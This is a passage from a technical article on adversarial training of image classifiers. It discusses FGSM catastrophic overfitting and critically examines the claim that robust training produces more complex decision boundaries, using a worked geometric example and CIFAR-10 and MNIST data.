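Wong and colleagues proposed starting FGSM from a random point within the limit. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, this helps mainly because it makes the perturbations shorter, and it does not prevent the collapse at larger ε. With the usual step of 1.25ε and then clipping to the limit, the perturbation is typically about 11% shorter in the l2 norm than plain FGSM's.

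After this collapse, a researcher who tests the network only with FGSM will wrongly conclude that its margins are large. Qin and colleagues reported that networks trained against weak attacks that take little compute had highly nonlinear losses near the training images and broke down under stronger attacks. Penalizing loss curvature, local linearity error or gradient misalignment during training also improved robustness.

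### Flat near the images, but more complex overall?

Mądry and colleagues expected robust training to need a more complicated boundary. They found that small networks that could learn MNIST with standard training failed to learn it under strong adversarial training, which supports this indirectly. A need for more capacity suggests a more complicated function, but doesn't show where or how its boundary bends.

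Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones claimed to confirm the hypothesis in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training* (2022). They define a boundary's complexity as its number of linear segments. Because nobody can count these directly in a large network, they base their argument on the positions of the training images.

Suppose an image lies at (0, 0) and the two nearest images of another class lie at (1, 2) and (1, −2), each 2.24 away. A robust classifier might be expected to keep the image's label everywhere within half that distance, 1.12, including at the point (1, 0). That point lies exactly between the other two images, so no straight line can have it on one side and both of them on the other. The classifier's boundary therefore has to bend around it.

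For each training image in a real dataset, Kienitz and colleagues took the d nearest images of another class, where d is the input dimension (3,072 for CIFAR-10). They then found the weighted average of those neighbours that lies closest to the image. If a classifier gives this point the image's label and gives the neighbours their own label, the boundary between the point and the neighbours cannot be flat.

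In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes is 2.75 apart, and half that distance is 1.375. The closest weighted average is 0.578 from its image. Of the 450,000 combinations of an image and another class, 132 have a weighted average within 1.375 of the image.

They then tested 13 robust networks from RobustBench on these 132 points. For comparison, they trained the same architectures from scratch without robust training. The table lists four of the robust networks, identified by the research group that trained each one, and the share of the points to which each network gave the original image's label.

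| Network | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | 62% | 79% |
| Ding and colleagues | 52% | 93% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 50% | 94% |
| Rice and colleagues | 54% | 92% |

Kienitz and colleagues infer that the robust networks have more complex boundaries, but their test is weak evidence about the whole boundary. It covers 132 points, and the ordinary networks also keep the label at half or more of them, so their boundaries must bend around those points too. The ordinary networks could have many more segments elsewhere, which the test would not detect. Larger margins alone could also explain the results, since they make a network more likely to keep an image's label at a point 0.6 to 1.4 away.

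On MNIST, the test gives no reason to expect a more complex boundary. The closest weighted average is 1.65 from its image, which is more than 1.20, half the smallest distance between images of different classes.

The inference, even if right, is compatible with the flatter boundaries that Paiton and colleagues measured. In the small example, two straight lines that meet at (1.2, 0), one through (0, 2) and the other through (0, −2), separate the points correctly. This boundary has two segments instead of one, but it is flat at the points nearest to the image, about 1.03 away.

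The two claims are not equally well supported, though. Paiton and colleagues measured curvature on deep networks and found it lower after adversarial training, even at boundary points between pairs of test images, where a boundary that winds between the classes might be expected to bend. The greater overall complexity has only been inferred from the positions of images and the labels of a few blurred blends.
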